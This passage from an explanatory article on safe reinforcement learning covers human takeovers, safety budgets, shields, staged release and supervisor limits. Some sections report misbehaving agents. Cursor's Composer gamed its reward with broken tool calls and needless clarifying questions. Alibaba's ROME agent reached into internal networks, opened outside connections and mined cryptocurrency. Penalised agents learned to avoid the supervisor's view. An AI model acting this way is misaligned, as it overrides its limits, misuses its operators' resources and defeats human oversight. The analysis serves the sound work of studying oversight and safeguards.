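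The researchers used HIL-SERL to train policies for twelve tasks, and each policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. For comparison, they trained other policies to imitate people. On most tasks, the imitators had as many practice episodes and takeovers as the HIL-SERL policies. On two tasks where takeovers were impractical, the imitators learned from demonstrations instead, 50 for one task and 200 for the other.

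| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Success of imitation | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Fit the top panel of a shelf | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Mount a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
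| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

A policy that succeeds 100 times in a row may still fail occasionally. One that fails once in 50 attempts, on average, has about a 13% chance of 100 straight successes, and in a factory it could ruin several parts a day.

The share of steps under human control fell during training and reached zero on the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plot it. Takeovers also got shorter, because the person had fewer mistakes to correct. Fewer takeovers can mean that an agent has learned to avoid them, but these arms completed their tasks, which an arm that stayed away from the memory slot could not have done.

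Takeovers were essential for some tasks. With ten times as many demonstrations but no takeovers, the arm flipped the object in every trial, but it inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never mounted the dashboard. Without demonstrations or takeovers, it failed at all three tasks.

Exploration did little damage in these experiments, partly because the designers had limited what the arm could do. On tasks that involved contact, a low-level controller restricted how hard the arm could push, so even random actions were fairly safe. After training, the arm assembled a motherboard from start to finish and the computer booted, so the delicate parts had survived.

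### Ignoring, imitating or penalising a takeover

HIL-SERL learns from what the person does during a takeover, but not from the person's decision to step in. Other systems imitate the person's actions, or count the decision to step in as a penalty.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake at the last moment, while a car penalized for the takeover learns to avoid getting into that position. Under HIL-SERL's rule, a car would learn what braking does there, and the task reward would determine whether approaching so fast was a mistake.

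In reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (RLIF), the agent receives −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. It gets no reward for the task itself, so a policy that is never interrupted gets the highest possible score. In 20 minutes on a real robot arm, the agent learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and it then succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success. Nobody had to write a task reward, which would be hard to do for unfolding a crumpled cloth.

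The penalty works only if takeovers happen at the right moments. Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated supervisors who were bad at the tasks. Some were good at noticing mistakes and usually stepped in when they judged their next action clearly better than the agent's, while others stepped in at random. The table gives scores with the weakest supervisors, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

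| Task (supervisor's own score) | Penalty, well-timed takeovers | Penalty, random takeovers | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a pen in a robot hand (about 10) | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walk on two legs (about 20) | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hop on one leg (about 15) | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With well-timed takeovers, the agent far surpassed the supervisor, because people can often spot a mistake without knowing how to correct it well. The imitators stayed much closer to the supervisor's level. When the supervisor was an expert at walking, timing hardly mattered, and the penalised agents scored 109 with well-timed takeovers and 107 with random ones.

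Randomly timed interventions add noise, but interventions that depend on what the supervisor sees can teach the agent to avoid being seen. Suppose a warehouse robot drops one box per trip, whichever of two aisles it uses. The supervisor sees the drop and takes over on 90% of trips down the near aisle, but only 10% of trips down the far aisle. Under RLIF's reward, the robot receives an average of −0.9 per trip in the near aisle and −0.1 in the far aisle. It therefore learns to use the far aisle, where it drops as many boxes. It would receive a higher reward by standing still, unless the supervisor also steps in when it is idle. The simulated lander that stayed away from the ground had found a similar solution.

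People seem to step in when a robot stops making progress. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) had eight people supervise simulated robot arms and recorded about 200,000 steps. Just before a takeover, the robot's latest action was about as good as at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps had usually stalled or reversed. This partly protects RLIF against idleness, since people will interrupt a robot that does nothing. It also means the penalty often falls on a step that was no worse than the others, and the algorithm has to work out which earlier steps led to the stall.

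The same study gives reasons not to imitate takeovers too closely. People's corrections were worse than their demonstrations, by the researchers' measure. The trained policies also often preferred different actions from people, such as grasping an object from the other side. A robot that imitates a person's left-hand grasp while learning its own right-hand grasp is trained toward conflicting actions.

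Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore give the agent a small bonus for the actions taken during a takeover, to encourage it to explore what the person did. Under an ordinary learning rule, this would also reward the mistake that caused the takeover. With a bonus of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the mistake would gain 0.45 in value because it led to the bonus. Their method, Q-OIL, prevents this by keeping two sets of estimates. The first includes only the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of later rewards from the first set, so the mistake gains nothing. When the researchers merged the two sets, success fell as they raised the bonus.

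On three tasks with a real arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the methods it was compared with, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. It also improved a pretrained two-armed robot, which then put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials. The best competing method never completed that task. In a test with four people supervising simulated arms, neither RLIF nor HIL-SERL's approach learned the tasks within the allowed practice time. HIL-SERL's perfect scores came with more practice, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a ranking can depend on the time limit.

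The best treatment of a takeover depends on how much the reward already covers. If a camera can reliably recognise a seated memory card, training can ignore the supervisor's decision to step in, which avoids teaching the robot arm to evade the supervisor. If nobody can write down the reward, as with driving manners, the takeover may be the only sign that something was wrong. Penalising takeovers is then useful, but it teaches the agent to prevent them, which is the same as behaving well only if the supervisor sees all parts of the job equally clearly.

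### Programs that take over instead of people

HIL-SERL needs somebody to watch the arm throughout training, and several systems from 2026 hand much of this work to software. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built a program that takes over when the arm stops making progress. It predicts the result of the current action and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the task has advanced. If V is the latest estimate, ΔVₖ the change in the estimate k steps ago and ε the expected progress per step, the program computes

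risk = (1 − V) × Σₖ cᵏ (ε − ΔVₖ),

where the sum runs over a short window of recent steps, and c is a number below 1 that gives older steps less weight.

Suppose V = 0.3, ε = 0.02, c = 0.9 and the window is five steps long. If the estimate hasn't moved for five steps, the risk is about 0.057. If it rose normally and then dropped by 0.02 on the last step, the risk is 0.028. A threshold between these values lets the arm back off briefly to realign a part but stops it from hovering. When the program takes over, it looks up a similar situation from earlier takeovers, finds a state from which that attempt went well, and moves the arm towards it.

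On five tasks, the program reduced the share of training steps under human control from 34.3% with HIL-SERL alone to 14.6%. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, which the paper's summary reports as a relative increase of 8.6%. Each task had only 20 test trials, so the gain amounts to seven extra successes in 100 and could be luck. The reduction in human control is better supported because it comes from three full training runs. However, the program still depends on human takeovers, because its memory consists of earlier ones.

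Deng and colleagues conclude that slow, unproductive exploration hinders this kind of training more than catastrophic failure does. They infer this from the number of takeovers their program replaced, but they did not record the reason for each takeover. The study by Teegavarapu and colleagues supports their conclusion, since people there also stepped in mainly when progress stalled. But nothing in that simulation could break, and laboratory arms work at a table with limited force, so catastrophes are rare by design in both settings. With a car, one crash may do more harm than months of hesitant driving.

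*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates takeovers with simple geometry. The system, AutoSERL, records one demonstration and compares the arm's position with a section of the demonstrated path, moving that section forward over time. If the arm strays more than 2 cm, the software moves it to the nearest point on the section, unless that would mean going backwards. If the arm gets stuck near the object for 20 steps, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the arm has completed the task with fewer than ten such interventions, the software permanently stops intervening.

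AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 trials on each of the six tasks. It learned to hang up a spoon in 35 minutes, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL, but took 8 minutes to learn to plug in a USB connector, compared with 6. After learning from a clumsy 99-step demonstration, the arm inserted a plug in 54 steps. However, these tests always started from the same position, and people still had to choose the recovery points and mark each success by hand.

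When Liu and colleagues let the guidance continue indefinitely on a drawer-opening task, the policy's performance without help peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. They suggest that the policy came to rely on the corrections, or that the software mistook small movements for being stuck and kept interrupting.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns when to help. At each decision point, a scheduler chooses between the arm's own policy, a return to a demonstrated path, and a program that combines ready-made movements such as opening the gripper. Using help slightly reduces the reward, which discourages the scheduler from using it needlessly. The system also withholds help at regular intervals to check what the policy can do by itself. The table gives averages over five tasks.

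| System | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Software controlled the arm for much of the remaining 99% of training steps. Together, people and software controlled it on 56% of all steps, slightly more than the share that people alone controlled under HIL-SERL. The policy controlled more of the steps as it improved. On a task that involved moving a ring, its share rose from 36% to 91% while its success rate rose from zero to 88%. Without the program of ready-made movements, the arm never learned either of the two tasks that Lin and colleagues tested this on. Much of the human effort has therefore moved from supervising the arm to writing that program beforehand.

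The results also vary with who runs the tests. AutoSERL matched HIL-SERL in tests by AutoSERL's developers but trails it by ten points in the table. HIL-SERL inserted a memory card in all 100 trials run by its own developers and in 17 of 20 run by Deng and colleagues. Different robot arms, tasks and practice times may explain these gaps, but developers also tend to know best how to tune their own system.

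### Blocking catastrophes in video games

A person can take over from a stalled arm to save time, but an older experiment used human intervention to try to prevent every catastrophe during training, including the first. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on three Atari video games and declared certain events catastrophic, such as shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of the slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking for the rest of training.

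Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where catastrophes were more varied, the rate fell fifty-fold, from 5 per 1,000 frames to 1 per 10,000, but did not reach the goal of zero.

Saunders and colleagues also tried the penalty without the blocking. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but the rate never reached zero. In Pong, even an agent that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophic action about once in 100 episodes. The probability its network assigned to such an action fluctuated between one in a billion and 30%. Random choice alone couldn't explain the attempts, because an agent that always took its highest-rated action made even more of them as long as it kept learning. When the researchers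 stopped both the learning and the randomness, the attempts stopped.

The proposed explanation is forgetting. An agent that avoids a danger stops collecting examples of it, while other experience keeps changing the network. Eventually the agent no longer rates the danger as bad, tries it again and has to relearn to avoid it. The avoidance that a penalty teaches may therefore not last, so the blocking had to continue throughout training.

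The human time needed to train the blocker is

time = (seconds per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed).

For Pong, the supervision time came to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The agent often attempted catastrophes at first, so examples were plentiful. An agent that had already learned to avoid them would attempt one only about every 100,000 observations, and the same supervision would take about 110 days. Prior training makes an agent safer, but collecting examples of its remaining dangerous mistakes then takes longer. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version would not scale to more complex games or richer environments.

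The figures for human time date from 2017, when game-playing agents learned from scratch and the blocker was a tiny network. A pretrained model can recognise many dangers from far fewer examples, but the arithmetic still applies to any danger that the blocker can learn only from examples that arise during practice. The experiment also used only catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment, such as a paddle entering a forbidden zone. Stepping in at the last moment would be too late for a delivery van that took the wrong motorway an hour earlier.

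### A coding model that learns from its users

Cursor, a code editor company, trains a language model called Composer to work on software. Composer can read and edit files, search a project and run commands. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated sessions that closely match the real product. Developers watch for unwanted habits and add rewards or penalties to correct them. At one point the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it used no tool except the command line.

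The report also gives some evidence on whether training narrows a model's behaviour until it stops exploring. Cursor found that the average and best scores across several attempts at the same problem both rose during training. If the model had only become more likely to use solutions it already knew, the best score should have stayed roughly flat.

Simulating a user's computer is much easier than simulating the user, so Cursor also trains Composer on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in Cursor's post *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (26 March 2026). The company collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current model and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become much worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions in a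 day.

The speed keeps training close to on-policy, because the model that generated the data is nearly the same as the one being updated. Jackson and colleagues say older data would make learning harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested versions of Composer 1.5 on different groups of users. With live training, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the users' code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are small. If the figures are relative and 10% of messages had been complaints, that share would have fallen to about 9.7%. Gains of this size may still be worthwhile for a product with many users, but the post gives no margins of error.

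Live training also produced two faults. In one, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls, such as a faulty request to open a file, when it was likely to fail at a task. The training software originally discarded any session with an invalid call, so Composer avoided a bad score.

A training method can produce this habit even though it never learns from a discarded session. Suppose Composer usually fails at a certain kind of task. Each failure makes a real attempt less likely, and because the probabilities of all its options must add up to 1, the other options become more likely. One of them is a broken call, which never gets a bad score to make it less likely because those sessions are discarded. The forum example in which software deleted interrupted episodes had the same flaw, since the action that led to deletion looked better than it was. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls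 in the data and scoring them as failures.

The other fault was harder to recognise because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and that part couldn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. It began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good then scores −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores better even if the request was clear. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward to stabilise it. Several theorems about mentors assume an agent that asks for help when it is unsure. Composer's case shows that an agent may also ask to avoid being scored on its work if questions carry no penalty.

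Both faults spread because the scoring rewarded them, so they were not exploration errors, although exploration probably played a part in both. The model must have produced its first broken call by chance, as it does any other unusual output. But if an unwanted behaviour becomes more common from one version to the next, developers should suspect the reward before they blame chance.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such faults are a greater risk in live training but also easier to catch, because a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done. This is plausible for a model that stops editing, but less convincing for harm that users don't notice soon. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. If someone discovers a security hole a month later, the discovery is unlikely to affect the reward for the edit that caused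 it, and the company could have released more than a hundred further versions by then.

Live training also exposes users to the model's exploration. A new version may also be worse in ways the tests miss, and customers will use it until the next version is released. The harm is modest when the model suggests edits, because programmers can reject them.

### An agent that misused its training computers

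ROME is a language-model agent built by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. It learned to carry out software tasks by reinforcement learning, using tools and running code. Its technical report, *Let It Flow*, describes actions during training that nobody had asked for and that its tasks did not require. The agent tried to reach parts of the company's internal network, opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the processors reserved for training to mine cryptocurrency.

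The training team discovered the problem through security alerts from Alibaba's cloud firewall, not from the agent's scores. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept returning at irregular times over several training runs. When the team checked the training logs, the alert times coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

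The developers responded by building tasks that contained security risks, with examples of how to complete them without breaking any rules, and using both in later training. This makes the behaviour less likely but not impossible, since the agent still chooses its actions. Restrictions on what its computers can reach, by contrast, work regardless of what the agent has learned.

Exploration explains some of this. An agent makes a huge number of attempts in training, and each is partly random. If one attempt in 100,000 includes something forbidden, a million attempts will produce about ten cases, scattered irregularly over the runs as the alerts were. But random actions alone can't be the whole explanation. Mining cryptocurrency takes a series of suitable commands, which the agent could find only because pretraining had made them plausible.

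Training may also have strengthened the behaviour. The developers describe it as a side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning, which suggests that wider access or more computing power somehow helped the agent with its tasks. The network connections might have helped, but it is harder to see how mining would help an agent pass a programming test. If the reward depended only on the test result, training would neither encourage nor discourage mining, and the habit could survive.

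The test suggested by Composer's faults would help identify the cause. If the forbidden actions became more common during training, and episodes with them scored better than those without, the reward was at least partly responsible. A low, steady rate would point to chance and pretraining. The developers' account doesn't include these figures, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, the agent could do harm only because its computers had more access than its tasks required.

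### Failures that leave no record

These cases cover a narrow range. The robots worked at tables, and their developers chose the tasks, which lasted seconds or minutes. Success rates and shares of human control are poor measures of damage, which may be what a factory owner most wants to know about. No experiment followed an agent through months of learning in a place its designers didn't control.

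The evidence on language models comes from the companies that built them. Cursor and ROME's developers published faults they could have withheld, which makes their accounts more credible. But Cursor chose which measurements to report, and outsiders can't examine either team's logs. Companies also have little reason to announce embarrassing faults they haven't fixed.

Some failures also go unnoticed by the people who would have to report them. Cursor caught the needless questions because it was already tracking how often Composer edited code. ROME's developers learned of the mining from a firewall that other people had set up for other purposes. If the firewall hadn't flagged it, they might have published their report without knowing about the mining. The known cases therefore prove that such failures happen, but nobody can calculate from them how often.

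## How to deploy an agent that will make mistakes

Developers can limit the harm from an agent's mistakes even when they can't find or remove them all. One early decision is whether the agent will keep learning after release.

If the developer freezes the policy, the agent stops trying actions just to learn about them, and later interruptions can't bias what it has learned. But it keeps every mistake it had at release, and it can't learn to correct new ones when the world changes. Freezing doesn't remove randomness either, since a frozen language model still draws its tokens at random.

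Suppose a robot that no longer learns sends 1% of parcels to the wrong bay on its first day, and changes in packaging add 0.1 percentage points a week. A robot that keeps learning stays at 1% but misdirects another 0.5% while exploring. The first robot has a lower error rate for five weeks and fewer total errors for ten. If the owner can retrain a copy elsewhere and install it every five weeks, the average error rate is about 1.25%, which is lower than either robot's average over a long run.

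Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2019) describe a compromise in which engineers run a fixed policy, record what happens, train the next policy on the records, and repeat. But a cautious policy's records cover only a small part of what could happen, so the next policy may be wrong about the rest.

The weights of most commercial language models usually stay fixed for weeks or months between releases, but Cursor replaces Composer's several times a day. Recommendation and advertising systems often retrain on recent clicks, because tastes change quickly and a bad suggestion does little harm. Developers have more reason to keep the policy fixed when a bad update could injure someone, as with robots or medical software.

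An agent can also change while its model stays frozen. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) surveys agents that keep memories and reusable skills between sessions, or whose search tools improve, without updates to the model's weights. This takes fewer resources than retraining and avoids the risk that the model forgets old tasks. But the report of the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites work from the Shanghai AI Lab in which particular incidents in an agent's memory weakened its safety training. A developer who wants a fixed policy therefore has to freeze the memory and tools as well, or reset them after each session.

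### Practising where mistakes cost little

Training in simulation lets an agent make its exploration errors without damaging anything real. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated tasks for testing safe learning methods. On one processor, a simulated arm completed 500 million training steps in 13 minutes. A real arm moving at the speed being simulated would need 116 days and would hit things throughout.

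Training in a simulator harms nobody as long as the agent can't reach anything outside it, but it doesn't prepare the agent for dangers the simulator leaves out. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that some systems, such as data-centre cooling, are too complex to model properly. Others vary too much, such as a robot arm that has to assemble whatever object comes next.

For agents that run code, the equivalent of a simulator is a *sandbox*, a closed computer environment with copies of the files and tools. Because a sandbox runs real software, it resembles the real environment more closely than most simulators do, but it is also easier for the agent to leave, as ROME's network connections showed. The restrictions must therefore be enforced outside the agent, where its commands can't change them.

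### A budget for harm

Some harm is a matter of degree. A delivery robot will occasionally brush against a shelf, and the owner may accept this if it stays rare. A *constrained MDP* expresses such a limit by adding a second signal, the cost c, to the ordinary reward. Write Cπ(s) for the expected discounted total cost of policy π from state s. The task is then to find the policy with the highest value among those that stay within a budget d:

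maximise Vπ(s) subject to Cπ(s) ≤ d.

A common method trains the agent to maximise reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the penalty per unit of cost. After each round of training, the software raises λ if the average cost was over budget and lowers it if the cost was under. This finds a λ that keeps the average cost within the budget, so the designer only has to choose the budget.

The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still occasionally cause a disaster. With a budget of 25 per episode, a policy with a cost of 5 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 2,000 in the other is within the limit, because its average is 24.95. The formula also covers only the policy that training should end with, so the agent may go far over budget during training.

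Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe learning methods, and one that ignores costs, on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Agents incurred costs for entering hazard zones, breaking a speed limit or putting the wrong foot on the floor. A method counted as safe on a task if its final policies averaged a cost below 25 per episode. The table shows the method that ignores costs and four of the safe learning methods.

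| Method | How it limits cost | Tasks where it was safe (of 24) | Tasks where it had the highest reward of any safe method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Not at all | 3 | 2 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a price λ | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 20 | 6 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | Switches to reducing cost when over budget | 14 | 3 |

PPOLag was the safest, but it rarely earned the most reward. Safety sometimes reduced performance only slightly, though. In one navigation example, an agent trained with CRPO avoided most hazards and still reached 31 goals, while an agent that drove straight through them reached 33. All of these agents had sensors that detected the hazards directly. When agents had to learn from camera images, none learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, even at the easiest level.

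Violations during training were much worse than the final scores suggest. Tomilin and colleagues measured four methods' average excess over the budget across training, at the easiest level. When P3O trained a humanoid body to run below a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the entire budget, although its final policy was safe. PPOLag also broke the limit during training but ended within it. FOCOPS stayed within the limit throughout, but it barely learned to run. On two of the three navigation tasks, all four methods went noticeably over budget, because the agent had to find out what was dangerous by running into it. P3O learned fastest on average and had the largest violations on seven of the eight tasks.

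Some researchers report the share of episodes that go over budget, which can rank agents differently than their average excess does. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two agents that adapt to new tasks from recent experience. On a task with a four-legged body, one went over budget in 18.4% of episodes and the other in 35.6%. Both had an average excess of about 2.2 per episode, because the first agent's violations were about twice as large.

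A violation rate also depends on when counting starts. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) defines the rate over all training episodes. *CSPO* (2026) counts violations only after the first 30% of training, which leaves out the period when an agent has learned least. Leaving out that period is reasonable for training in a simulator, but would be misleading for a robot that learns on a factory floor.

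### Blocking actions before they happen

A budget allows some harm, so it doesn't suit actions that must never happen. For those, developers can add a *shield*, a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any that its rules forbid. A shield works against both exploratory actions and ordinary errors because its check doesn't depend on why the agent chose the action. If its rules cover every dangerous action and its information about the situation is correct, no dangerous action gets through. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite a method of this kind that let an agent learn a task without any violations.

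Writing complete rules is hard because danger often begins several steps before the harm. A car travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If its shield only forbids actions that would cause a collision within one second, the shield activates 20 metres from the wall, and the car still hits the wall at about 14 metres per second. The shield has to block acceleration much earlier, before anything looks wrong, which requires a model of how the car moves.

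Designers can learn such a model from data, but then the shield inherits the model's errors. *CAPSULE* (2026) describes a method that corrects an agent's actions using a learned model of how the agent's body moves. In a test with a one-legged hopping body, the method led to fewer violations than any other method it was compared with, but it didn't eliminate them.

A software agent's shield may forbid the command that deletes a customer database but still allow the agent to destroy the same data by overwriting every row. Listing permitted actions is safer than listing forbidden ones, though it also blocks useful actions that nobody thought to include.

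A shield also affects learning, since it interrupts the agent. If the software records only the replacement action, the agent gets no evidence that its own choice was bad and may keep preferring it. The agent then looks safe only while the shield is running, so it would be a mistake to remove the shield just because the agent has a long clean record.

### Confirmation, staged release and rollback

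Many actions are harmless in one setting and disastrous in another, so no fixed rule can separate safe actions from dangerous ones. The agent can instead ask a person before doing anything irreversible. Bengio and colleagues quote guidance from Singapore's regulator that lists four occasions for asking: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. They also describe OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asks before taking actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some tasks.

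Confirmation guarantees that somebody approved each action the software identified as irreversible, but they may not have understood it. If a person receives 200 requests a day and reads one in ten properly, they miss nine out of ten harmful requests. If the software requests confirmation only for the 20 actions that nobody can undo, they can read every request properly with the same effort.

Staged release limits the harm from errors that testing missed. The developer gives a new version to a small share of users and widens the release if nothing goes wrong, so an error reaches fewer people before somebody notices it. Rare errors can still go unnoticed in a small stage. If an error harms one session in 10,000, a first stage of 3,000 sessions has a 26% chance of including at least one case, compared with 95% for a stage of 30,000. Delayed harm is harder to catch. If it takes a month to appear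 and each stage lasts a week, the new version may have reached everyone by then.

Rollback means returning to an earlier policy when a new one turns out to be worse. It works only if the developer has kept the old version, including any memory and tools it depends on, and if those still suit current conditions. Rollback also changes only what the agent does next. Google Cloud has proposed "undo stacks" for reversing what the agent has already done, which Bengio and colleagues describe as groups of actions that people can reverse as a unit. Undoing actions can restore a file, but some effects can't be reversed this way, such as someone having read an email.

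### What a clean test record proves

How much of this protection an agent needs depends on how often it fails, which developers estimate by testing. Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If an agent has a small, independent probability p of failing on each trial, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is about e^(-pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if an agent completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all n trials without a failure.

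The arm that succeeded in all 100 trials under HIL-SERL could therefore still fail up to 3% of the time, and AutoSERL, with 50 successes in 50 trials, could fail up to 6% of the time. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. At one minute per trial, this would take one robot almost six years and 100 robots three weeks. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

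The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. A million attempts from the same starting position provide little evidence about other positions. Likewise, KataGo's long record against ordinary opponents did not reveal its vulnerability to the attack that beat it. Some models can also detect when someone is testing them and may behave differently in use, a problem that Bengio and colleagues list as a research priority.

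Small tests can also rank agents wrongly. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a comparison whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 samples and 4 with 500. In another of Verma's training runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so a rising training score can't replace a separate test.

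### Why an update weakens earlier evidence

Test results describe the policy that took the test. Suppose an update changes the agent's choice with a probability of at most δ in any situation. Over a task of T steps, the old and new policies behave identically except with a probability of at most Tδ, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + Tδ.

If an update changes one choice in 1,000 and a task takes 100 steps, Tδ is 0.1. Even after three million clean trials of the old policy, we can guarantee only that the new one fails in at most about 10% of tasks. The worst case is that every changed choice leads to a failure. Most updates are far less harmful, but we can't tell from the old trials whether a particular update is.

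Developers can use an old policy's trials to evaluate a new policy by giving more weight to the trials the new policy would be more likely to produce. For each trial, they divide the new policy's probability of each action by the old policy's and multiply the results together. Over many steps, these weights become extreme. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of the 100 actions in a trial, that trial gets a weight of about 13,800. A few trials then determine almost the whole estimate. If the old policy never took some action, developers can't learn from its trials what happens when the new policy takes it.

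Retraining from scratch is a bigger change still. Tomilin and colleagues repeated the same training with different random numbers, and the results varied widely. The 95% margin of error on the average score was about 40% of that average with three training runs and 22% with five. So if one training run produces a safe policy, that is only weak evidence that another run of the same method will too.

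The problem gets worse the more often an agent is updated. Composer gets a new version every five hours, so Cursor would have to run about 170 trials a second to repeat three million trials for each version. Developers of fast-changing agents instead run smaller tests, and rely on quickly detecting and rolling back any failures the tests miss. This is sensible when mistakes do little harm, but not when even one failure is unacceptable.

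### How much a human supervisor can catch

Several of these safeguards depend on a person noticing a problem and responding in time. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how quickly 26 people in a driving simulator took back control from an automated car at 70 miles per hour when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which the car would travel about 60 to 800 metres. People probably react faster in an emergency, but even two seconds is too slow to correct many errors.

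Supervisors' attention also fades. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. After half an hour, they detected 10% to 15% fewer jumps. Good agents make supervision harder, because a supervisor who sees one error a month has almost nothing to do on most days and gets little practice at stepping in.

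Bengio and colleagues report that both Anthropic and Perplexity consider "approval fatigue" a core weakness, since users who are asked to approve many actions one at a time start to approve them without looking. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit this by flooding reviewers with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries. But Anthropic's measurements show that experienced users let an agent act without approval more often and also interrupt it more often. They seem to move from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble.

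The experiments with robot arms give a rough limit on how many agents one person can supervise. In two comparisons, people steered arms learning under HIL-SERL for 34% and 54% of training steps. At those rates, one person could supervise at most two arms and one arm respectively, even if the arms never needed help at the same time. UniIntervene reduced the share to about 15%, which would allow six. But if six arms each need help 15% of the time, independently of one another, at least two will need it at once about 22% of the time, so each arm must be able to wait safely for help.

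These figures count the time people spend steering agents but not the time they spend watching them. They come from agents in training, and a finished policy needs less help. An office worker could probably supervise dozens of reliable software agents if each one paused when it was unsure. This fails when an agent is confidently wrong, because nobody is watching it. Developers increasingly use other AI systems to watch agents. These systems don't get tired, but Bengio and colleagues note that people may struggle to verify the oversight system itself.

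### When stopping is dangerous

A supervisor who reacts in time still needs a safe way to intervene. A vacuum cleaner can stop safely, but a drone that stops its motors falls, and a car that stops in a motorway lane obstructs the traffic behind it. A program halted halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies.

Designers therefore need a *fallback action* that brings the system to a safe state from wherever it is. For a car, this might mean slowing down, switching on the hazard lights and leaving the lane. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems hold for any interruption policy, so designers can't use them to choose the fallback action.

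A fallback that is safe in most situations can be dangerous in others. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then began its standard manoeuvre of pulling over, and dragged her about six metres. Staying still would have been much safer. To choose the right fallback, the system may have to judge the situation while its sensors or software are failing.

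This is a reason to keep the fallback simple and to run it on separate hardware with its own sensors. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention a watchdog controller that takes over when a learned policy breaks a safety limit, but they advise against relying on it. It can also fail, or may take over too late. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, an article on the European rules in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, points out that a fallback's safety is only an assumption until somebody has tested it. For software, the article suggests falling back on human review, an earlier model, simple fixed rules or a refusal to act.

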